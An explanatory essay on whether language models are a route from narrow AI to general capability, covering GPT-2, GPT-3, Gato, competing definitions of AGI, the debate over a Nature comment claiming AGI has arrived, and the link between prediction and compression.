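# Are Language Models a Route from Narrow AI to General Capability?

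## From single-task systems to language models

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do work that normally takes human thought. For most of its history, the field produced single-task systems, also called narrow AI, such as programs that played chess, sorted photographs or suggested diagnoses. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends more on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, than on hand-written rules. Since about 2019, researchers have found that a single language model can translate, calculate, answer questions and write programs. Some researchers expect further work on language models to lead to general capability, meaning competent performance over a wide range of tasks, including tasks nobody built the system for. Others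 think something is still missing, such as experience of the physical world or a way to keep learning after release.

### Systems for one task

A traditional chess engine searches through possible moves and replies, and uses an evaluation function to score how good each position is. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the strongest engines combined search with game-specific adaptations and evaluation functions that human experts had refined by hand over several decades. Little of that work carries over to other games. A formula that weighs pawns and king safety is useless in Go, which has no pawns or kings.

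The same paper introduced AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that did without the handcrafted knowledge. AlphaZero started from random play with only the rules, and within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Only the learning procedure was general, and it produced a separate single-task system for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the network's input and output layers were designed by hand for each game, and that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

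An image classifier gives a photograph a score for each label on a fixed list. Its makers train it on photographs that people have labelled, adjusting its weights until the right label tends to score highest. To add a label, or to make the system count the dogs in a picture instead of naming the breed, they need new labelled photographs and more training. Such classifiers can also lose accuracy on pictures that differ from those they were trained on. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) found that classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, were much less robust to such differences than CLIP, an equally accurate OpenAI model trained on 400 million images paired with text. Learning from text and images together had also given CLIP other skills, such as reading printed words and guessing where a photograph was taken.

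An expert system has no training stage. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and wrote the answers down as hundreds of if-then rules, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 feature from the AI news site Transformer. The rules left out whatever the doctors could not put into words. The best-known program of this kind was MYCIN, and John McCarthy (1996), one of the founders of AI research, described a case its rules handled badly. For a patient with the cholera bacterium in his intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. To adapt MYCIN to heart disease, its makers would have had to interview cardiologists and write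 new rules.

This was still roughly the case in 2019, when Radford, Wu and colleagues called current systems "narrow experts rather than competent generalists" in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They suspected that the standard method contributed to this. Developers collected examples of correct behaviour on one task, trained a system to imitate them, and tested it on similar examples. Systems trained this way scored well on the tests but were brittle.

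### How a language model works

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-2, which Radford and colleagues trained at OpenAI, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The method for choosing the vocabulary starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together, so a common word usually becomes one token and a rare word becomes several.

Given a run of tokens, the network puts out a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability and "trombone" almost none. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

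$$p(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

Here $s_i$ is the token in position $i$, and the bar means "given everything before it".

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The training program runs text through the network and adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability that the network gave to each token that actually came next. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 when the network gave the true token one chance in two and about 4.6 when it gave it one in a hundred. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token, so developers can train on as much text as they can collect. For GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, OpenAI used 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, with some from books and Wikipedia.

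After pretraining, the weights can stay fixed. A user writes a prompt, which is the beginning of a text. The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. Nearly all of these networks use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017.

None of this mentions tasks. They come in through the prompt, as in these three cases, which resemble prompts that OpenAI's researchers used:

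| Task | Text given to the model | Likely continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | good morning = bonjour; thank you = merci; good night = | bonne nuit |
| Arithmetic | 12 plus 7 is 19; 30 plus 5 is 35; 48 plus 76 is | 124 |
| Question answering | The author of *On the Origin of Species* was | Charles Darwin |

The model uses the same weights and performs the same operation in every row. Only the text differs, and the model has to do the task to continue the text correctly.

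Radford and colleagues argued that pretraining should make this possible. A single-task system estimates the probability of an output given an input. A general system must also take account of which task it is doing, and language can express the task, the input and the output together as one string. A model that predicted all text perfectly would also perfectly predict the French half of every English–French pair in that text, which amounts to translating the English half. The same goes for every other task that people have written down. They acknowledged that this was a slightly toy setting, and that the open problem was whether training could get anywhere near that ideal in practice. Their training data, drawn from the web, did contain demonstrations of translation, such as a remark that the word "perfume" is "somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'"

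### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI tested that idea with GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights. It was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages, chosen because Reddit users had linked to them and others had approved. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the training goal as simply predicting the next word. The researchers then ran the model on standard language tests without training it on any of them.

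GPT-2's results were uneven, and poor on some tasks. On a test of questions about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100, matching or beating three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 example questions. Humans score 89. Translating from French, it scored 11.5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, while the best system trained without paired sentences scored 33.5. But GPT-2's training text included only about 10 megabytes of French, because the researchers had tried to remove all non-English pages. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article. The summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article, but the score fell by 6.4 points without the prompt, so the prompt was selecting the task. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly. Radford and colleagues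 judged its performance "far from use-able" in practice, but they were interested that the larger of their four models did better on task after task.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) followed that lead. They kept nearly the same design but raised the number of weights to 175 billion, more than a hundred times as many. They tested the model, GPT-3, in three conditions. Zero-shot prompts held only an instruction, one-shot prompts added one worked example, and few-shot prompts held as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The weights did not change in any condition. The researchers used the term in-context learning for picking up a task from the prompt alone, and the model loses whatever it gains this way when the prompt is removed.

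GPT-3 performed much better when given examples. Its French-to-English score rose from 21.2 with an instruction alone to 33.7 with one example and 39.2 with the full set. On the factual questions on which GPT-2 had scored 4.1%, few-shot GPT-3 scored 29.9%. It added two-digit numbers without error, three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time, and four-digit numbers correctly about a quarter of the time. OpenAI's next-largest model, with 13 billion weights, got two-digit sums right only half the time. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), an outside survey of the field, noted that GPT-2 had mostly lacked this ability to do untrained tasks from few or no examples.

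To check whether GPT-3 had just memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit addition problems and found 17 out of 2,000. The wrong answers also looked like failed calculation, such as a missed carry. The researchers disclosed that a bug had left some test material in the training text, and they marked or withheld results that it might have inflated. They also made up tasks that the web was unlikely to contain. One was to recover a word with stray punctuation inserted between its letters. GPT-3 got 8% right with only an instruction and about 67% with a hundred examples. Another was to use an invented word after a single definition. Given the definition of to "screeg" something as to swing a sword at it, the model wrote a sensible sentence about two people screeging at each other.

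GPT-3's abilities also had odd gaps. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and no model in the series could take a reversed word and spell it forwards. Brown and colleagues left open whether in-context learning means learning a new task from the prompt or recognising one met in training, and they thought the answer probably varied from task to task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate in pretraining, but using invented words and unscrambling letters look more like new learning. The distinction matters because a system that only recognises old tasks would be broad but unable to go much beyond its training data.

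### Gato, a generalist by design

In 2022 DeepMind tried a more direct route to breadth by deliberately training one network on many tasks. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) described Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion weights that learned 604 tasks. It played Atari video games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm, all with the same weights. To make this possible, DeepMind converted all the data into tokens. Images became sequences of small patches, button presses became whole numbers, and robot joint movements became numbers sorted into 1,024 bins. The network then learned to predict the next token, as a language model does, though the training penalty counted only errors in predicting text and actions.

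Most of Gato's training data for games and robots came from specialist systems that had already learned the tasks one by one. Gato imitated them, and on more than 450 of the tasks it scored more than half as high as the specialist. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a version of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44.

New tasks were harder for Gato. The team held four tasks back from training and tested a smaller version of Gato on them to save computing power. Its prompt was too short for a useful demonstration, so they trained it further on each new task and compared it with networks that had been pretrained on less data or none. Broad pretraining helped most on two of the four tasks. On a third, pretraining on similar tasks alone worked just as well, and on Atari boxing a network that started from scratch did better than any pretrained one. The robot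 results were better. Gato's earlier training in stacking had only covered putting red blocks on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network without the pretraining.

Gato could mainly do the kinds of tasks its makers had trained it to do, while GPT-3 could attempt tasks that nobody had listed in advance. The comparison is not quite fair, because Gato had to control a robot in real time and so had less than a hundredth as many weights as GPT-3. *RoboCat* (2023) compares DeepMind's later robot system with Gato, and that system also needed separate further training for tasks outside its original set.

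### What developers added later

In 2020, Brown and colleagues wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits". They suggested three additions, all of which developers later adopted: learning the training goal from people, training on images, and reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which outputs that earn a reward become more likely.

GPT-3's most pressing fault was that it continued text when people wanted it to follow instructions. A model trained only to predict text may well answer a question with more questions, since web pages often list questions together. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model further on instructions paired with good responses. Developers then added reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people reward the answers they prefer. As Transformer explains, this mostly pushes the model to express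 in an agreeable way what it has already stored.

More recently, developers have turned to tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programs that must pass tests or mathematics with a known result. The model attempts a task, a checker marks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to success. *Transformer* credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but says most of models' knowledge still comes from pretraining. This method builds on an earlier discovery about prompts. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes how adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer got models to write out intermediate steps and solve reasoning problems with decent accuracy.

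GPT-3 handled only text, but by 2025 the leading systems also took in images, audio and video, searched the web and ran code (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*). Running such a model in a loop with its tools makes it an agent, able to take many steps towards a goal. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that writes the prompts, passes the model's commands to the tools and feeds the results back, repeating these steps until the job is done.

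These changes have broadened the term "language model". In the strict sense it means a text predictor alone, such as GPT-3 as it came out of pretraining. In the broad sense it means the whole trained system, including reinforcement learning, images and often tools. van Duijn and colleagues use the term both ways and sensibly flag the difference where it matters, since some disputes depend on which sense is meant. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has said that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). If he means text predictors alone, GPT-3's developers said something close to it in 2020, and hardly anyone at the leading companies is counting on text prediction alone. If he means the broad sense, his claim is much bolder. The ambiguity also lets both sides cite the same success. When reinforcement learning makes a model better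 at mathematics, one person can treat the result as progress in language models and another as proof that language modelling was not enough by itself.

In late 2026 the strongest models are language models in the broad sense. A year earlier, Negele and colleagues could already list gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a place among the world's best competitive programmers, and agents that restructured whole codebases on their own. Since then the best models have gone on to prove long-open conjectures, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Transformer describes current models as able to carry out many long, complicated tasks without human oversight, "though certainly not all". It reports that they still have trouble in open-ended situations with no clear right move, where it is hard to tell which action deserves a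 reward.

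## What general capability means

A model that proves open conjectures but gets stuck when there is no clear right move is generally capable under some definitions but not others. Most of these are definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Mark Gubrud introduced the term in a 1997 article on military technology. He used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do any part of an industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. From 2001, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term among computer scientists with a simpler meaning, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) recounts this history and notes that the simpler definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

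### Breadth and level of performance

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine earlier definitions of artificial general intelligence and drew up a grid that classifies systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task, ranked against adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

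| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General systems, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2 Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4 Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess) | None |
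| 5 Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structure) | None |

"Levels of AGI" requires a general system to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system's level is the one it reaches on most of these tasks, so excelling at a few does not raise it. In 2023 the leading language models wrote short essays and simple programs at the Competent level but were only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so the paper rated them Emerging AGI. It judged Competent AGI to be closest to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI.

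Today's models are no longer weak at mathematics, and on many written tasks they would rank well above the median professional. It is hard to say whether that makes them Competent AGI, because Morris and colleagues did not specify the tasks or the share of them that a system must pass, though they expected that share to be very high but below 100%. They wrote that a tester can rule a system out by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI, and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

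The grid also has only two columns, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that this makes generality all or nothing. They proposed five degrees of it instead. Gato, with its 604 tasks, was hardly narrow, but it learned new tasks poorly, so it fits neither column well. A later paper by DeepMind researchers, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), treats the grid as a first step and adds a list of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

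### A profile of human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) had already built a scoring system on such a list. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". Their list comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and working out which scores rise and fall together. Each of the list's ten domains counts for 10% of the total score.

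| Domain | Example of what a test asks for | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a list, then reversing it | 2 | 4 |
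| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses of a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Telling whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Simple tasks against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues count only a score of 100% as AGI, so neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 qualified. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, and ten of those came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, because the standard is an educated adult and the mathematics tested goes no further than calculus, so a model that proves open conjectures can score no higher. Programming is not a separate domain, and they deliberately left out physical skills and the specialised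 know-how used in paid work.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the underlying theory does not settle how to weight the domains, adapt human tests to machines or treat memory. For example, a tester must decide whether notes that a model saves to a file count as remembering. The equal weights matter less than they seem to for deciding whether a system qualifies, because a system that scores zero in any domain fails under every weighting that gives that domain some weight. The weights do affect how close a system appears to be, and readers may take the percentages as a measure of that closeness.

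### Learning, and performance across all environments

François Chollet would not accept either kind of score as a measure of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he treats skill as the output of intelligence, and defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". This efficiency is relative to what the system had built in (its priors), how much it has practised (its experience), and how far the new tasks differ from the practice. If two systems have the same built-in knowledge and the same practice, the one that ends up with more skill is the more intelligent. Without this correction, a developer could get a high score on almost any task by using enough data.

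Under this definition, a list of a model's abilities cannot settle whether it has general capability. GPT-3 used an invented word correctly after reading one definition of it, which looks like very efficient learning. But it had already been pretrained on 300 billion tokens, far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime. GPT-3 learned extremely slowly if those tokens count as experience, but it learned some things fast if they count as prior knowledge, like what a newborn child inherits from evolution. Chollet built the ARC puzzles to test this kind of efficiency. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), he has also said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make such tests any more.

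Legg and Marcus Hutter had earlier tried to capture generality in a formula. They reviewed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and distilled them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its intelligence. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and whose total reward is bounded, and $\mu$ is one of them. Rewards represent success at a goal, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $\mu$. Each environment is weighted by $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so every extra bit halves its weight. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and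 one that needs 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion. The agent's score is the weighted sum of its expected rewards over all environments.

A chess program scores badly by this measure, since it can earn rewards in only a tiny part of $E$. But nobody can compute the score exactly for any agent, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two further problems. The ranking of agents depends on the language the programs are written in, because the language affects their length. And environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost entirely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. *Measuring Intelligence through Games*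 (2011) discusses a practical alternative, which is to replace $E$ with a smaller set. This brings back the question of which tasks to include. The formula is an ideal that tests can approximate, but it can't establish how generally capable present language models are.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses a similar but easier test. AGI must do most such work at or above human level, across a wide range of domains, but it does not have to pursue goals by itself. The report compares this definition with two targets from surveys of AI researchers. High-level machine intelligence means machines outperform humans at every task.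 Full automation of labour also requires that the machines actually be used in the economy. Forecasts can differ by decades depending on which target they use.

Morris and colleagues liked that the charter offers a yardstick and ignores how a system works inside. But they doubted that economic value covers all of what people mean by intelligence, such as emotional understanding, and pointed out that law or custom may stop employers from using a capable system. Present models have not brought about full automation, since people still do most paid work. It is much harder to tell how much of that work the models could do if employers let them. The charter is also unclear about physical work, though Morris and colleagues guessed that OpenAI did not mean to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

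This definition has mattered financially. An agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI gave Microsoft special access to OpenAI's technology that was to last until OpenAI announced AGI. The companies revised the agreement in October 2025. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reported that the revision required an independent panel of experts to verify any such announcement.

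### One system under five definitions

Suppose a system performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults in mathematics and programming. It gets half marks on vision tests, which puts it below the median adult. It can learn from what a user shows it, but it forgets what it learned when the session ends. It matches a well-educated adult in all other cognitive respects, and it has no body.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
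|---|---|---|
| Grid of Morris and colleagues | Probably Competent AGI | It reaches the median on most tasks, provided that learning within a session counts as learning a skill |
| Profile of Hendrycks and colleagues | 85%, so not AGI | Eight domains at 10, vision at 5, memory storage at 0 |
| Chollet's efficiency | No verdict | Nothing is known about its built-in knowledge or its training |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not AGI | It would have to beat people at most valuable work, including work that builds on months of experience |
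| RAND's definition | Borderline | It could match people on self-contained assignments, but not in jobs that depend on remembering |

The system's lack of memory affects nearly all of these verdicts, to different degrees, while its outstanding mathematics affects hardly any. Morris and colleagues list the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite of generality but do not say how long the learning has to last, so a strict tester could refuse to call the system general. Under the economic definitions, the verdict depends largely on whether the unit of work is a task or a job, because someone who forgot everything overnight might do well at one-day assignments but would struggle to run a project.

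### The argument that general intelligence has already arrived

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, argues that it does. Its four authors work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science. Erika Johnson summarised the argument for the University of California.

1. General intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It takes breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real depth within them. Individual humans have it.
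2. It does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, which no human has. Nor does it require a humanlike design or better-than-human ability. A body, goals of one's own and fast learning are also inessential.
3. People judge each other's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. No single test is decisive, but evidence builds up. The same standard should apply to machines.
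4. The evidence comes in three tiers. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Language models have reached the first two.
5. General intelligence is the best explanation of that record, as it would be for a person. So if individual humans have it, current language models have it too.

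For the first tier, Johnson cites an experiment of March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The four authors did not rely on the third tier, which very few people ever reach. Since then, language models have proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. That is strong evidence for the third tier in one science, but it adds more depth than breadth to the case. Mathematics also has the unusual advantage that a computer can check the answer.

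In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on Daily Nous, a philosophy blog, Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour. In principle, an enormous look-up table with a stored reply to every possible input could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin thinks people should use everything they know about a system, including how it came about. For example, shoppers can usually tell by looking that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but they should stop relying on its appearance if they learn that shops are stocking good imitations.

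*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter to *Nature*, makes a more ambitious version of this objection. Vannacci argues that nobody fully knows how human minds produce behaviour, so intelligence has no rival as an explanation. For language models, there is a rival explanation, the statistical optimisation of token prediction, which Vannacci considers sufficient. Establishing general intelligence would therefore require finding behaviour that this known mechanism cannot fully account for. *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci's longer account in Italian, calls such evidence possible in principle, but it is hard to see how. If neuroscientists one day explained every step by which a brain produces speech, the brain would fail Vannacci's test too. Knowing what training rewards also does not explain how the finished weights arrive at a correct proof. Leon Bergen, one of the four *Nature*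 authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

Maudlin is still right on the more modest point that knowing a system's origins can justify lower confidence in its test scores, as when test questions turn up in its training data. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that developers increasingly train models on benchmarks or on data much like them, so high scores are weak evidence of how the models will handle unfamiliar situations. It also cites an experiment in which language models and people judged the reliability of news sources. They often agreed, but where the evidence was thin, the people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident verdicts. This is good evidence that the models and people judge differently, but it does not refute the third premise, because the difference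 showed up in behaviour.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues are less convincing on two other points. They say that claims of success depend on weakening the original meaning of AGI, which they take to be flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. But Gubrud's 1997 definition was partly about usefulness to industry and armies, so AGI had no single original meaning. They also played down AI proofs in mathematics, saying that these were mostly fast recombinations of existing techniques and that some of the problems were just obscure. The point about obscurity does not apply to the famous conjectures that models have proved since.

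The first two premises are hard to reconcile. Daniel Story noted on Daily Nous that the *Nature* article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses demands for a body as human-centred bias. If some human cognitive tasks involve controlling movement, a system without that ability lacks part of what the definition requires. To support the claim that intelligence doesn't require a body, the article gives the examples of Stephen Hawking and an alien that communicates only by radio. Will Conner replied that these may show intelligence without showing general intelligence. Conner also found it plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations, and thought it too quick to answer that an oracle can be intelligent while speaking only when asked.

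The *Nature* comment directly disagrees with Chollet about learning. It says that a chess master who needed ten years to reach mastery is just as good as one who needed a single year. Chollet could agree about the chess and still call the faster learner more intelligent. The comment's conclusion therefore holds up fairly well if general capability means what models can do on request, but much less well if it requires efficient or lasting learning. The comment and Quattrociocchi and colleagues nearly agree on economic definitions, because both reject commercial value as a test of intelligence.

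### Whether any intelligence is general

The *Nature* paper sets aside the view that not even humans have general intelligence, calling it coherent but remote from most discussion of AI. That view has well-known supporters. LeCun, who has long held that human intelligence is specialised and prefers to speak of human-level AI, said in July 2026 that the G in AGI is nonsense. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that intelligence is "a meaningless concept in and of itself".

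Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue for a milder position. They accept that a system can achieve many goals in many environments, but deny that this ability is a single capacity or fits on a single scale. To get one number, someone has to divide up all possible tasks, weight them and combine the results, and another equally reasonable scheme will give a very different number. The usual choice of tasks also favors humans by leaving out things they cannot do, such as detecting electric fields in water or calculating a hundred digits of pi in their heads. If this is right, people on both sides are often too quick to treat a silly mistake as proof that a model lacks general intelligence, or a high IQ score as proof that it has some. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* comment, similarly describes human-level intelligence as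 a tangle of abilities, and so answers the comment's title question yes in one sense and no in another.

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, disagrees with LeCun. LeCun's view has some mathematical support, since no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every conceivable learning problem with equal weight on each. But most of those problems are pure noise, and nobody needs to solve them. Wilson's research stresses that real problems tend to share simple structure, which lets one method work well in many fields. Legg and Hutter's formula similarly gives simple environments more weight. So LeCun is right if "general" means good at every possible problem, but in the more ordinary sense of being good at a wide range of problems that actually come up, some systems are plainly more general than others. Even Chilson and Schwitzgebel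 say that chess programs are narrow compared with people by almost any plausible measure.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose to measure that directly and drop the word "intelligence". They define the generality of a model $M$ as its expected performance over a range of tasks:

$$E_G(M)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is the model's score on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ gives the probability of drawing each task. The formula does not assume a hidden quality behind the scores or a permanent list of tests. Dhar and colleagues add that an average is not enough, because two models can have the same average even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails easy ones. They therefore also measure how success falls as tasks get harder. A tester still has to choose $Q$, and drawing tasks from office work will give today's models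 far higher scores than drawing them from housework.

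## The case that language models lead to general capability

Many of the people who build language models think they already have most of what general capability requires. OpenAI's chief scientist is one of them. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, puts the view in terms of computing power: over a span of years, AI keeps getting more intelligent as developers train it on larger computers, and new algorithms are mostly discoveries made along the way. Much of the reasoning behind this comes from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. The argument has five steps:

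1. A model can't predict text really well without modelling what the text is about.
2. Prediction error falls predictably as developers add weights, data and computing power.
3. As the error falls, the model can do a wider range of tasks.
4. Reinforcement learning turns what the model has learned into reasoning and action.
5. So more training of both kinds will lead to general capability.

Researchers have tested the first four steps. The conclusion also needs an assumption missing from the list, that text and checkable tasks can together teach everything a general system has to do. Most critics of the view dispute that assumption.

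### Prediction as compression

In a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Sutskever gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective names the culprit on the last page. A model that gives the right name a high probability must have kept track of the clues and alibis. Hinton made a similar point on American television that year, saying that a system has to understand the sentences to predict the next word very accurately.

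To measure how well a model predicts, researchers average its training penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true next token, over a whole text. The average is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. With logarithms to base 2, each penalty is a number of bits. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". With invented probabilities for two models, it might go like this:

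| Next token | Better model | Bits | Worse model | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 1/16 | 4 | 1/64 | 6 |
| like | 1/4 | 2 | 1/16 | 4 |
| chocolate | 1/32 | 5 | 1/256 | 8 |
| **Total** | | **11** | | **18** |

The better model's loss is 11 ÷ 3, or about 3.7 bits per token, and the worse model's is 6. Developers usually use natural logarithms instead, which gives 2.5 and 4.2.

Training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text. If a sender and a receiver have copies of the same model, the sender can use arithmetic coding to compress each token into almost exactly the number of bits in the table. The receiver's copy produces the same probabilities, so the receiver can recover each token from the bits.

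In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, to compress images and audio. Chinchilla shrank patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. It shrank recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it must have picked up the patterns in each picture or recording as it went along.

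A model might compress a text well just because it has memorised it. To guard against this, Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, tested three Qwen3 models on news articles published a year after the models' release. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. The standard program gzip compressed the articles to 3.03 bits per byte, the smallest model to 0.80 and the largest to 0.60. The largest model needed 1.87 bits per byte for *Finnegans Wake*, which James Joyce wrote in a largely invented language.

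However, the receiver needs the model as well as the compressed file. When Greene added the size of the weights, the smallest model needed about 4,800 bits per byte for the one-megabyte news file. The model would need nearly three gigabytes of similar text to overtake zstd, a stronger standard program than gzip. But the sender doesn't have to send the weights if both sides start from the same random weights and train their copies in step as the text arrives. The total number of bits sent is then the sum of the losses during training, so a model compresses well only if it learns quickly. This brings compression closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning.

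A model that compresses text well has found patterns, but these may be patterns in the wording rather than in the world. Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) by training a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They could work out the board position from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match. Vafa, Chen and colleagues got a less favourable result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), using turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. Their model nearly always gave a legal next turn, but the street map implied by its answers included streets that don't exist, and it handled detours badly.

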